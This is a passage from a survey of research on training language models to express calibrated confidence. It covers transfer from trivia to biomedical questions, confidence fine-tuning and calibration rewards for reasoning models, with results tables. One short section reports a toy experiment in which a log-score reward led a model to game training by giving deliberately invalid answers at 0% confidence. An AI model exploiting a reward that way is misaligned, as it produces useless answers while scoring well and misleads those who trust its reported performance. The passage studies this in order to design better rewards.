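|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.7% | 63.3% | 0.108 | 0.367 |
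| Jeopardy | 65.7% | 64.1% | 0.088 | 0.359 |
| SciQ | 56.9% | 56.1% | 0.213 | 0.439 |
| BioASQ | 38.9% | 38.0% | 0.342 | 0.620 |
| Biographies (per claim) | 46.8% | 39.9% | 0.266 | 0.601 |

The calibration-trained model has a much lower ECE than the baseline on every set and is no less accurate. Band and colleagues conclude that their method generalises well to new distributions.

The baseline is easy to beat, though, because the researchers assign all its answers 100% confidence, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. On BioASQ it is wrong 62% of the time, so its ECE is 0.620. Almost any hedging would lower that figure. If the trained model had given the same answers but stated 65% confidence in each, its ECE would have been about 0.00 on TriviaQA, 0.01 on Jeopardy, 0.08 on SciQ, 0.26 on BioASQ and 0.18 on the biographies. All five figures are lower than the model's actual results.

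So the ECE figures alone can't show that the model learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Band and colleagues address this with reliability diagrams. On TriviaQA, the model uses a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy stays close to the stated confidence throughout. They report that the model also varies its confidence on BioASQ, but that alone doesn't mean its more confident answers are better. They give no AUROC or Brier scores, which would have measured this on each dataset.

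### Keeping an advantage and staying calibrated

The trained model's lead over the baseline in ECE stays about the same as the questions move away from trivia, at 0.26 on TriviaQA and 0.28 on BioASQ. But the trained model's own ECE triples, from 0.108 to 0.342. Training removes 71% of the baseline's calibration error on TriviaQA and 45% on BioASQ. On all five sets, the trained model is better calibrated than one that never hedges, but readers can take its percentages roughly at face value only for trivia, not for biomedicine.

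The accuracy and ECE on BioASQ put limits on the model's mean stated confidence. The ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because the average of absolute gaps can't be less than the absolute value of the average gap. With an accuracy of 38.9% and an ECE of 0.342, the mean confidence lies between 4.7% and 73.1%. It equals the upper limit if the model isn't underconfident at any confidence level. The same calculation works for the other datasets.

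| Test set | Accuracy | Lowest possible mean confidence | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.7% | 53.9% | 75.5% |
| Jeopardy | 65.7% | 56.9% | 74.5% |
| SciQ | 56.9% | 35.6% | 78.2% |
| BioASQ | 38.9% | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| Biographies (per claim) | 46.8% | 20.2% | 73.4% |

The upper limits are nearly the same on all five sets, while accuracy ranges from 39% to 66%. If the model's errors are mostly overconfidence, as they usually are for language models, then its stated confidence averaged about 75% on every set and was barely lower on harder questions.

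A much lower mean on BioASQ would require an unusual pattern of errors. With a mean of 55%, underconfident answers would have to contribute 0.09 to the ECE. That could happen if the model understated its confidence by 30 points on 30% of answers, but this seems unlikely for a small model on expert biomedical questions. Band and colleagues printed two randomly drawn BioASQ paragraphs, and both put 70% on their leading answer. One names the right gene for Tay-Sachs disease. The other, on which proteins a cell-growth pathway needs, gives the correct family only 10%. Two paragraphs are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a mean near the upper limit.

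Some of the error may come from the scoring, which counts a paragraph with no answer as wrong with 100% confidence. The researchers chose this as the harshest treatment. They describe such paragraphs as rare, but don't say whether the paragraphs are equally rare on every set.

Suppose a reader deciding whether to answer a question loses 0.4 for saying "I don't know" and 1 for a wrong answer. A reader who sees 70% confidence will answer, because the expected loss is only 0.3. If answers given at 70% are right 65% of the time, the average loss is 0.35 and answering is still the better choice. If they are right only 40% of the time, the average loss is 0.6 and the reader should have declined. A reader of the baseline's paragraphs, which express no doubt, would also have answered and lost 0.6 on average. Both readers make the same mistake, even though the trained model's confidence is off by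 30 percentage points and the baseline's by 60.

### What the answer key added

The reward based on TriviaQA's answers is only one of several sources of the improvement over the baseline. Band and colleagues also tested the model at intermediate stages, which helps to separate these sources. In the simplest version, which involves no training, Llama 2's prompt contains eight examples of summaries with confidence, and the model then writes in the same style. The researchers did not run this version on the biographies.

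| Version of Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality baseline | 0.367 | 0.359 | 0.439 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| Eight example summaries in the prompt | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.476 | – |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.313 | 0.389 | 0.301 |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.213 | 0.342 | 0.266 |

On BioASQ, the eight examples account for about half of the improvement (0.144 of 0.278). Fine-tuning on summaries adds 0.087, and the reward adds another 0.047. Much of the apparent transfer from TriviaQA therefore comes just from getting a model to express doubt.

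The last step is better evidence of transfer, because only that step trains the model on correct answers. It lowered the ECE on all five sets, by between 0.035 and 0.100, and on BioASQ and the biographies the confidence intervals before and after don't overlap. Some of the reduction on TriviaQA comes from better answers, since the reward also increased accuracy by almost four points, which narrows the gap for an overconfident model. On BioASQ, accuracy rose by less than half a point, so nearly all the improvement must come from the stated confidence. Learning from trivia answers therefore made the model's confidence on biomedical questions more accurate, though only by about five points.

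Calibration is much worse on BioASQ than on TriviaQA even without calibration training. The researchers also scored Claude's summaries of eight Llama 2 paragraphs for each test question, where the confidence reflects only how often Llama 2 repeats a claim. These summaries have an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA and 0.374 on BioASQ, almost the same deterioration as in the trained model. Llama 2 evidently repeats incorrect claims on biomedical questions, and TriviaQA training can't be the cause.

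GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, also had a higher ECE on BioASQ than on TriviaQA. With eight example summaries in its prompt, it scored 0.281 on BioASQ and 0.119 on TriviaQA, although it answered 61% of the BioASQ questions correctly. The trained Llama 2, a small model, could match the much stronger GPT-4 on questions close to its trivia training set, but GPT-4 did better on the sets furthest from it, BioASQ and the biographies. On the biographies, GPT-4's ECE was 0.210 when the prompt simply asked it to include probabilities.

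The experiment didn't include a model trained on biomedical questions, so we can't tell how much of the rise in ECE came from training on trivia and how much from the model's size or the training method. If a model trained on biomedical questions had an ECE of 0.10 on BioASQ, most of the trivia-trained model's 0.342 would be due to the wrong choice of questions, but if it had 0.30, that choice would hardly matter and the cause would be the model's size or the method. The comparison would have been hard to run because BioASQ has only 1,515 suitable questions, while the three stages of TriviaQA training used 70,000.

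### Human readers

All the results so far depend on Claude as the reader. Band and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with crowd workers on 1,008 questions. The trained model had an ECE of 0.116 at 60.1% accuracy, and the baseline had an ECE of 0.404 at 59.6% accuracy. The baseline's ECE again equals its error rate, so people did read its unhedged paragraphs as certain.

Unlike ordinary users, the workers saw the correct answer next to each paragraph and were told to read literally. They reported how much confidence the paragraph gave its leading answer and whether that answer was correct. The researchers chose 15 of 117 applicants through tests of unambiguous examples, and later removed five whose judgements agreed poorly with Claude's. This selection would itself bring the human results closer to the simulated ones. Even so, the correlation between human and Claude readings of the trained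 model's confidence was only 0.63, so the two kinds of reader agree better on average than on single paragraphs.

The human test supports the claim that a model trained against a surrogate reader also works for people who read carefully, but only for TriviaQA, since the researchers didn't use human readers for the other datasets.

### How far the tests depart from trivia

Jeopardy is very similar to TriviaQA. Both ask about general knowledge, the model's accuracy on them differs by one point, and Claude first rewrote the Jeopardy clues as direct questions. The low ECE of 0.088 on Jeopardy shows that the model didn't just memorise features of one collection, but it is weak evidence of calibration on real requests. SciQ and BioASQ are a stronger test because they change both the subject and the difficulty, and their ECE is two to three times as high as TriviaQA's.

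None of the three changes the form of the request, because Claude rewrote every question using the same "Write a paragraph about ..." template that the model had seen throughout its training. The resulting requests look odd. For example, one is an exam question about the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, reworded as a request for a paragraph. Someone with a family history of the disease would be more likely to describe their situation and ask whether they should get tested.

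The template also narrows what the test measures. In the definition, the reader's later question can be anything related to the request. In the question-set experiments, it is always the question from which Claude made the request, so only one claim in each paragraph affects the test score or the training reward. In the Tay-Sachs paragraph, the model gives 70% to the correct gene, HEXA, and 30% to another gene, GAA. It then adds, "I believe", that GAA encodes the enzyme beta-glucuronidase. This is false, but the error affects neither the reader's forecast nor the score.

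The biographies test the model on a different task, with a new prompt ("Write a paragraph bio about" a named person) and a score that counts every factual claim. Claude splits each biography into claims, drops the subjective ones and checks the rest against passages from Wikipedia. It keeps percentages as they are and converts verbal expressions of confidence using a table from an older study of how people use them, where "likely" means 75% and "almost certain" means 95%. The trained model's ECE on this task is 0.266, which is worse than on SciQ and better than on BioASQ. So training that rewarded one claim per paragraph does carry over, in part, to whole paragraphs.

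The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret here because each model chooses which claims to make. The trained model is right more often, 46.8% against 39.9%, but Band and colleagues attribute such gains to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. In their sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the baseline gives years for his moves between teams, while the trained model gives a 75% chance that he was a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". The trained model also says it is uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. A reader would correctly conclude that the model is unsure, but might still believe he was born in one of those countries, when he is South African.

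Even the biography prompt is a single template that researchers wrote and applied to a list of people that other researchers had compiled to test factual accuracy. No test set contains requests from actual users or the questions those users later had to answer.

### The case for using trivia anyway

Band and colleagues' main argument for using trivia is that real queries and the outcomes of users' decisions are hard to obtain. Their training method works the same way wherever the questions and answers come from, so a developer who obtained better data could use it without changing anything else.

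The theoretical guarantees about decisions assume that the training covers the real distribution of requests and questions. Band and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that the model's generalisation "may justify" it. The Jeopardy results give this some support, but the BioASQ results don't, because the guarantees apply to calibrated forecasts and an ECE of 0.342 is far from calibrated. On biomedical questions, a reader who used the model's percentages to predict the losses from relying on it would greatly underestimate them.

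Band and colleagues list two limits besides the need for more representative questions. Most of the model's confidence statements are plain percentages, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether people and models interpret phrases such as "fairly confident" in the same way. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't apply it to models they can reach only through a company's interface. In the published version, they add that the model's stated confidence can still differ from the true likelihood, and that people should use such models to aid their own judgement, not to replace it.

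## Experiments with short answers: one training dataset or many

Short answers are easier to generate and score than paragraphs, so most researchers who train confidence use them and can try more combinations of training and test sets. Jiang and colleagues found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021) that three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave poorly calibrated probabilities to their answers. Fine-tuning the models or adjusting the probabilities afterwards improved calibration. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to predict from a question alone whether it knew the answer (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. Later experiments show how much of this problem larger or more varied training sets can fix.

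### A thousand graded answers from sixteen benchmarks

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each to judge their own answers. Each model answered questions, a grader marked the answers right or wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the graded answers. The copy reads a question and its answer, then chooses "yes" or "no" for whether the answer is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the confidence. The method therefore needs two sets of weights, one for answering and one for judging.

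The training set has about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks. The main test is MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. A strong language model grades the open-ended answers.

Kapoor and colleagues compared several ways of training. The one that needs the least compute is a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal features as input and leaves the model unchanged. The probe alone beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. On open answers, good performance also required changing the model's features, which the researchers did with LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights.

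Adding a penalty during training for departing from the original model's predictions cut the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised the AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Two versions of a model can therefore rank their answers almost equally well even when one has nearly three times the calibration error of the other.

The amount of data mattered less. Kapoor and colleagues varied the training set from 200 examples to 20,000 and found that about 1,000 were enough to beat the untrained methods on open-ended MMLU. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples. If 1,000 examples were drawn evenly across the benchmarks, only about 60 would come from each.

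### New subjects, new formats and questions without answers

The same researchers tested three kinds of shift, including a shift in subject. Their training set had almost no social science questions, which make up a substantial part of MMLU, yet the fine-tuned models had similar ECE and AUROC on social science and on other subjects. The theoretical bound is useless here because the density ratio for social science questions is enormous, but the models evidently extrapolated well anyway. Their task was easier than a chatbot's, though, because MMLU's economics questions look much like its physics questions.

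To test format separately from subject, Kapoor and colleagues trained models on either the multiple-choice or the open-answer form of MMLU and tested them on the other. The fine-tuned models often still beat an untrained baseline, but going from multiple choice to open answers was harder than the reverse. In that harder direction, the probe did not transfer well, but the version with LoRA and a worded question did. Trained only on multiple choice, that version even outperformed a probe trained on open answers.

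Kapoor and colleagues give no reason for the asymmetry, but their other results suggest one. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and the probability the model gives that letter is a good indication of whether it is right. A model trained on such questions can rely largely on this clue. Open answers lack an equivalent because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", share the probability between them, and longer wordings tend to get less. In their tests, the average probability of an open answer's words was generally a poor guide to correctness, even for stronger models. Training on multiple choice can therefore teach a model to depend on a clue that open questions don't provide. A model trained on open answers has to judge their content, which it can also do for multiple-choice answers.

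Answer options also affect how confident a model should be, because they make a pure guess much more likely to be right. A model that learns its confidence on questions with options will be overconfident without them unless it adjusts. Users rarely supply options, so a developer who trains on exam questions needs the training to carry over in the harder direction, from questions with options to questions without them.

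The last test used SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no known answer. The fine-tuned models were calibrated on the answerable questions and less confident on the unanswerable ones than models that had not been fine-tuned. This is encouraging, because the training questions all had known answers. But confidence in an answer to an unanswerable question should be close to zero, and a model can be less confident than an overconfident one without coming near that.

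### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Kapoor and colleagues' main training set mixes 16 benchmarks, so their results give little evidence of how well training on any single benchmark would have worked. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained models on single datasets as well as on a mixture. The models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, learned to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 next to each answer.

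Their training targets come mostly from the model itself. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers count how many answers match the most common one. They then find how often the most common answer is correct across all questions in the dataset with the same level of agreement. In their example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with mostly ten options per question, agreement of eight in ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. The model then learns to give its most common answer with a written confidence of about 35%, plus a little random noise. The researchers use the answer key only to calculate one accuracy rate for each of the eleven possible levels of agreement.

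The other two training sets were TriviaQA and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that the model had to answer with a bare integer. For GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers used 2,000 training questions from each of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and 800 from TriviaQA. The table gives each measure before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE, Llama 3.1 70B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 70B |
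|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
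| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.73 → 0.74 |

Training on a different dataset lowered the ECE in all twelve cases. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average reduction was about 80% as large as the reduction from training on the matching dataset, and for Llama it was about half. The gains in AUROC carried over much less, at about 30% for GPT-4.1-mini and 25% for Llama.

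The ECE figures overstate the benefit of training, however. To get a more even spread of agreement, Steyvers and colleagues discarded many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, from both the training and test sets. The discarded questions were mostly easy. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 54% of all MMLU-Pro questions but on only 31% of those in the test set. Before training, the model's average stated confidence was about 90%, so its ECE of 0.61 would have been below 0.4 on the full dataset.

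With test sets this hard, almost any training that lowers the stated confidence will reduce the ECE. A model that always stated its accuracy on the training set would have had a lower ECE than the trained model in five of the twelve transfer tests, and would have tied in a sixth. The trained models did clearly better than this constant when the test set was TriviaQA. After training on GSM8K, for example, GPT-4.1-mini had learned to raise its confidence on easier questions. Only 23% of its most common answers on GSM8K were right, but it must have stated at least 41% confidence on average on TriviaQA, where it got 51% right.

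### Why trivia transferred worst

TriviaQA was the worst of the three training sets for transfer. After training on it, GPT-4.1-mini still had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, and Llama had 0.51. Transfer to TriviaQA worked much better, and both models were better calibrated on it after training on MMLU-Pro than after training on TriviaQA itself.

The training targets probably explain much of this. On trivia, the agreement between a model's answers is already close to its accuracy. Used as a probability, Llama's agreement score had an ECE of 0.03 on the TriviaQA test set, compared with 0.15 on MMLU-Pro and 0.23 on GSM8K. A model trained on trivia therefore learns to state a confidence almost equal to its agreement. On mathematics, where it often repeats the same wrong answer, its confidence should be much lower than its agreement, but its training hasn't taught it that. A model trained on MMLU-Pro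 or GSM8K has learned to make at least some of this adjustment.

Two other causes may have contributed for GPT-4.1-mini. Its TriviaQA training set was less than half the size of the others. Training on trivia also reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, which widened the gap between its accuracy and its stated confidence. Llama's accuracy fell only from 30% to 27%, though, and its ECE was even higher.

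The shift between these datasets may well be a pure covariate shift. But the models have to estimate their chances of being right from internal signals such as agreement, and the same signal can correspond to different chances on different kinds of question.

### Pooling datasets and combining tasks

Steyvers and colleagues also trained both models on the three datasets together. On each dataset's test set, the pooled version did about as well as the version trained on that dataset alone. They then tested the pooled version on three benchmarks that none of the models had trained on: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning tasks).

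The researchers also tried training a model to pick which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons did not reliably improve confidence scores, or vice versa, though both tasks seem to require the same self-knowledge. Training GPT-4.1-mini only on comparisons did not improve the average calibration of its confidence scores on the three new benchmarks, and their AUROC fell slightly. Training it only on confidence scores did not improve its comparisons. Training on both together improved most of the confidence scores further.

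| Model and test set | ECE before | ECE, scores only | ECE, scores and comparisons | AUROC before | AUROC, scores only | AUROC, scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
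| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Llama's results on medicine and law are impressive. With both kinds of training, its ECE on LegalBench fell from 0.34 to 0.03, although the only legal benchmark material in its training was the law questions in MMLU-Pro. On TruthfulQA, however, calibration got worse for both models. They answered about 80% of those questions correctly, so the roughly 90% confidence they stated before training was nearly right. The training questions were much harder, and probably made the models underconfident.

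Even so, GPT-4.1-mini learned more from the pooled training than to lower its average confidence. Its accuracy across the three training sets was about 32%. If it had stated 32% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been about 0.46 on TruthfulQA, 0.36 on MetaMedQA and 0.30 on LegalBench. With training on scores alone, its actual ECE was 0.18, 0.18 and 0.20.

Adding comparisons to the training did not always help. Llama became worse at comparisons when it trained on both tasks. On the new benchmarks, the share of pairs in which it picked the question with the higher agreement fell from 69% to 66%. For GPT-4.1-mini, that share rose from 67% to 73%. Steyvers and colleagues tested only these two models and caution that the pattern may not hold for others.

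### From trivia to biomedicine with short answers

Band and colleagues' trivia-trained model had an ECE of 0.342 on BioASQ. A later experiment with the same pair of datasets had a much better result. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained confidence on TriviaQA or Jeopardy and tested it on 2,719 biomedical questions from BioASQ. They mainly wanted to know whether confidence keeps up as a model learns, so they used checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B.

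In their method, the model reads a question and a candidate answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 9. The confidence score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each and scaled to between 0 and 1. They adapted this from ConfTuner, Li, Xiong and colleagues' method for training models to express confidence in words. The training minimises the log loss on about 5,000 questions from one dataset.

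Wang and colleagues compare two ways of using the answer key. In the first, they train on early checkpoints and test on later ones. In the second, which they call the oracle, they train and test on the same later checkpoints. The oracle is closer to what a developer does when training confidence into a finished model. The table shows the oracle's results and the error from using the model's accuracy on the trivia dataset as the confidence for every answer.

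| Model | Trained on | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, BioASQ | ECE, same dataset | ECE, BioASQ | ECE of the constant, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 0.890 | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.145 |
| Marin 8B | TriviaQA | 0.901 | 0.801 | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.234 |
| Olmo 3 32B | TriviaQA | 0.898 | 0.805 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.168 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Jeopardy | 0.888 | 0.780 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.274 |
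| Marin 8B | Jeopardy | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.027 | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Jeopardy | 0.894 | 0.770 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.290 |

Calibration and discrimination both got worse on BioASQ, but the ECE stayed below 0.10 in every case. The models answered far fewer biomedical questions correctly than trivia questions, and they lowered their confidence accordingly. On Jeopardy, accuracy fell by 27 to 34 points, yet the trained models' ECE was about a quarter of the constant's.

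So trivia training doesn't always leave a model badly calibrated on biomedical questions. Several differences may explain why Band and colleagues' result was so much worse. Their model wrote paragraphs that stated its confidence in percentages, whereas Wang and colleagues judged short answers and read the confidence from the model's own probabilities. The newer models also knew more biomedicine. Most of the checkpoints had an accuracy of about 50% or more, compared with 39% for Band and colleagues' model.

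Wang and colleagues also started with a better confidence signal. When Band and colleagues based confidence only on how often Llama 2 repeated a claim, the ECE on BioASQ was 0.374. Wang and colleagues computed a similar measure, the total probability a model gives to all wordings of its answer, and its ECE on BioASQ was between 0.048 and 0.087 before any confidence training. Their models had not been trained as chat assistants. The researchers note that models without this training often have well-calibrated probabilities, because they are trained only to match the distribution of text.

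The oracle also beat the versions trained on earlier checkpoints, but Wang and colleagues report that its advantage largely disappears on BioASQ. They base this on contrast sets, which contain only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. Confidence based only on a question's difficulty is useless there, because the question is the same for both checkpoints. On TriviaQA, the oracle's AUROC on contrast sets was higher for all three models, by 0.03 to 0.14. On BioASQ, it was higher in only three of six comparisons, and only slightly.

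On the full BioASQ set, though, the oracle had the lower ECE in all six comparisons, for example 0.055 against 0.108 for Olmo 3 32B trained on TriviaQA. Fresh labels from one subject, for the model in use, therefore still improved calibration on another. Both methods learn from correct and incorrect answers, so the comparison can't show what the answer key itself contributes.

### Variety or quantity

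Adding more questions of the same kind does little to help with the kinds that are missing, whose density ratio stays infinite however large the training set is. The experiments are consistent with this, since Kapoor and colleagues got most of the benefit from the first 1,000 examples of a varied mixture.

Whether variety itself helps is harder to establish. Steyvers and colleagues argue that confidence training transfers better when it spans several domains, citing their comparison task. After GPT-4.1-mini trained on one dataset, its agreement with the reference ranking rose by less than one percentage point on average when it chose between questions from another. After it trained on all three, agreement rose by three to nine points on the new benchmarks. But the single-dataset and pooled versions were tested on different benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference. The pooled training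 set was also larger than any single dataset.

The gain from combining confidence scores with comparisons is somewhat better evidence that variety helps, because both tasks used the same underlying training questions. However, the combined model was still trained on more examples in total. Neither group ran a clean test, which would fix the number of examples, draw them from one, three or sixteen datasets, and evaluate every version on the same new benchmarks.

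Training on several datasets is not always necessary, as Wang and colleagues showed with TriviaQA alone. The choice of a single dataset also matters. For all three of their models, training on TriviaQA transferred better to BioASQ than training on Jeopardy did, with an AUROC about 0.03 higher and a slightly lower ECE, although the two datasets look much alike. For Steyvers and colleagues' models, MMLU-Pro was a better choice than TriviaQA. Dataset size is therefore a poor guide to how well a training set will transfer, and a developer would do better to test several candidates on questions from outside those datasets.

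### Does ranking transfer where calibration does not?

Discrimination might transfer more easily than calibration, since it requires only that confidence put answers in the right order. Calibration also requires the right level of confidence, which depends more on the answer key. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw agreement without converting it to an accuracy, AUROC stayed about the same but ECE was 0.27 higher on average.

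*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes this separation further. It computes a risk score from the probabilities of the words as an unmodified language model writes an answer, giving extra weight to short stretches of high uncertainty, such as a doubtful digit or name. The formula and its settings are the same for every task and use no graded answers. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the score had an AUROC of 0.835 on TriviaQA, 0.825 on arithmetic problems, 0.786 on multilingual questions and 0.641 on TruthfulQA. So one fixed formula can rank answers usefully on quite different tasks, though not equally well.

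The formula's score ranks answers but can't show what proportion of them are right. Xu and colleagues warn that the score isn't a calibrated probability until someone has adjusted it using graded answers. On TruthfulQA, the model got only 86 of 817 questions right. Even after adjustment, the ranking added little there. The Brier score was 0.092, compared with 0.094 for always stating the overall accuracy.

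Trained confidence only partly follows this pattern. In six comparisons on BioASQ, Wang and colleagues' oracle always had a higher AUROC than the untrained measure based on answer probabilities, by 0.02 to 0.07, but it had a lower ECE in only two. Trivia training improved the ranking of biomedical answers more reliably than their calibration. After pooled training, GPT-4.1-mini likewise had a better AUROC but a worse ECE on TruthfulQA.

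In the tests with a single training dataset, by contrast, ECE fell steeply, while AUROC rose only a little and sometimes dropped. The overall level of confidence carried over because the training and test sets were all hard and the untrained models were extremely overconfident on all of them. On TruthfulQA, which is easier, the same kind of correction made calibration worse. A lower ECE on a new dataset may therefore reflect that it is about as hard as the training data, and developers cannot count on that being true of real requests.

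Errors in level are easier to repair than errors in ranking. With a few hundred graded answers from the target, a developer can find that a model's percentages are 20 points too high and lower them all with a simple formula. No such formula can separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both much the same confidence. For a developer who can grade some real answers, it therefore matters more that discrimination carries over than that the level does. A developer who can't grade any has to rely on the level the model learned in training, without being able to check it.

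## Experiments with reasoning models rewarded for calibration

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. This training already uses an answer key, so developers can reward calibration as well as correctness.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.3 and "I don't know" gets 0, so the training favours guessing. The average reward for guessing is the same whether the model states 30% confidence, states 90% or gives no confidence level, so the reward doesn't correct any overconfidence the model already has.

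In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, which lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed, but its average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The trained model stated 85–100% confidence on every dataset, and its ECE on each was about equal to its error rate.

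Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, looked for the reason in three small Qwen3 models. They measured confidence as the probability a model gives to the word or letter that states its decision. When they sampled 64 responses to each question, at least 94% had confidence above 0.99, whether or not the decision was correct. Reinforcement learning can only favour responses that a model produces, so it had almost no low-confidence responses to favour.

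Yaldiz and colleagues also replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different answer. The models switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again with near certainty. So the probability of the final word reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

### Correctness minus squared error

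Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, the reward works out as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
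|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

Overstating the confidence lowers the average reward by 0.36, the square of the 0.6 exaggeration. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating that probability honestly gives an average reward of p². The model therefore does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability, as Damani and colleagues prove.

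The combination doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. Suppose the reward is λc − S(q, c), where λ is the bonus for a right answer and S is the penalty from the scoring rule. The theorem then requires

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every }p.$$

The left side is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at the same stated confidence. If this penalty exceeds the bonus, a model that states low confidence can gain by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough.

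With the log score and a bonus of 1, an honest guess at 30% earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero. The wrong answer pays better whenever the model's best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right. (Band and colleagues' log reward avoids this problem because it scores the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer.)

Damani and colleagues trained a model on a toy task, predicting the next draw from five options after seeing at most five draws. With the log score, the model learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy were both zero. With the Brier score, it got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log version didn't fail this way, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

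The theorem identifies the statements that earn the highest reward on each question. It doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to make them, or that its confidence will be calibrated on questions unlike those in training.

### RLCR on new datasets

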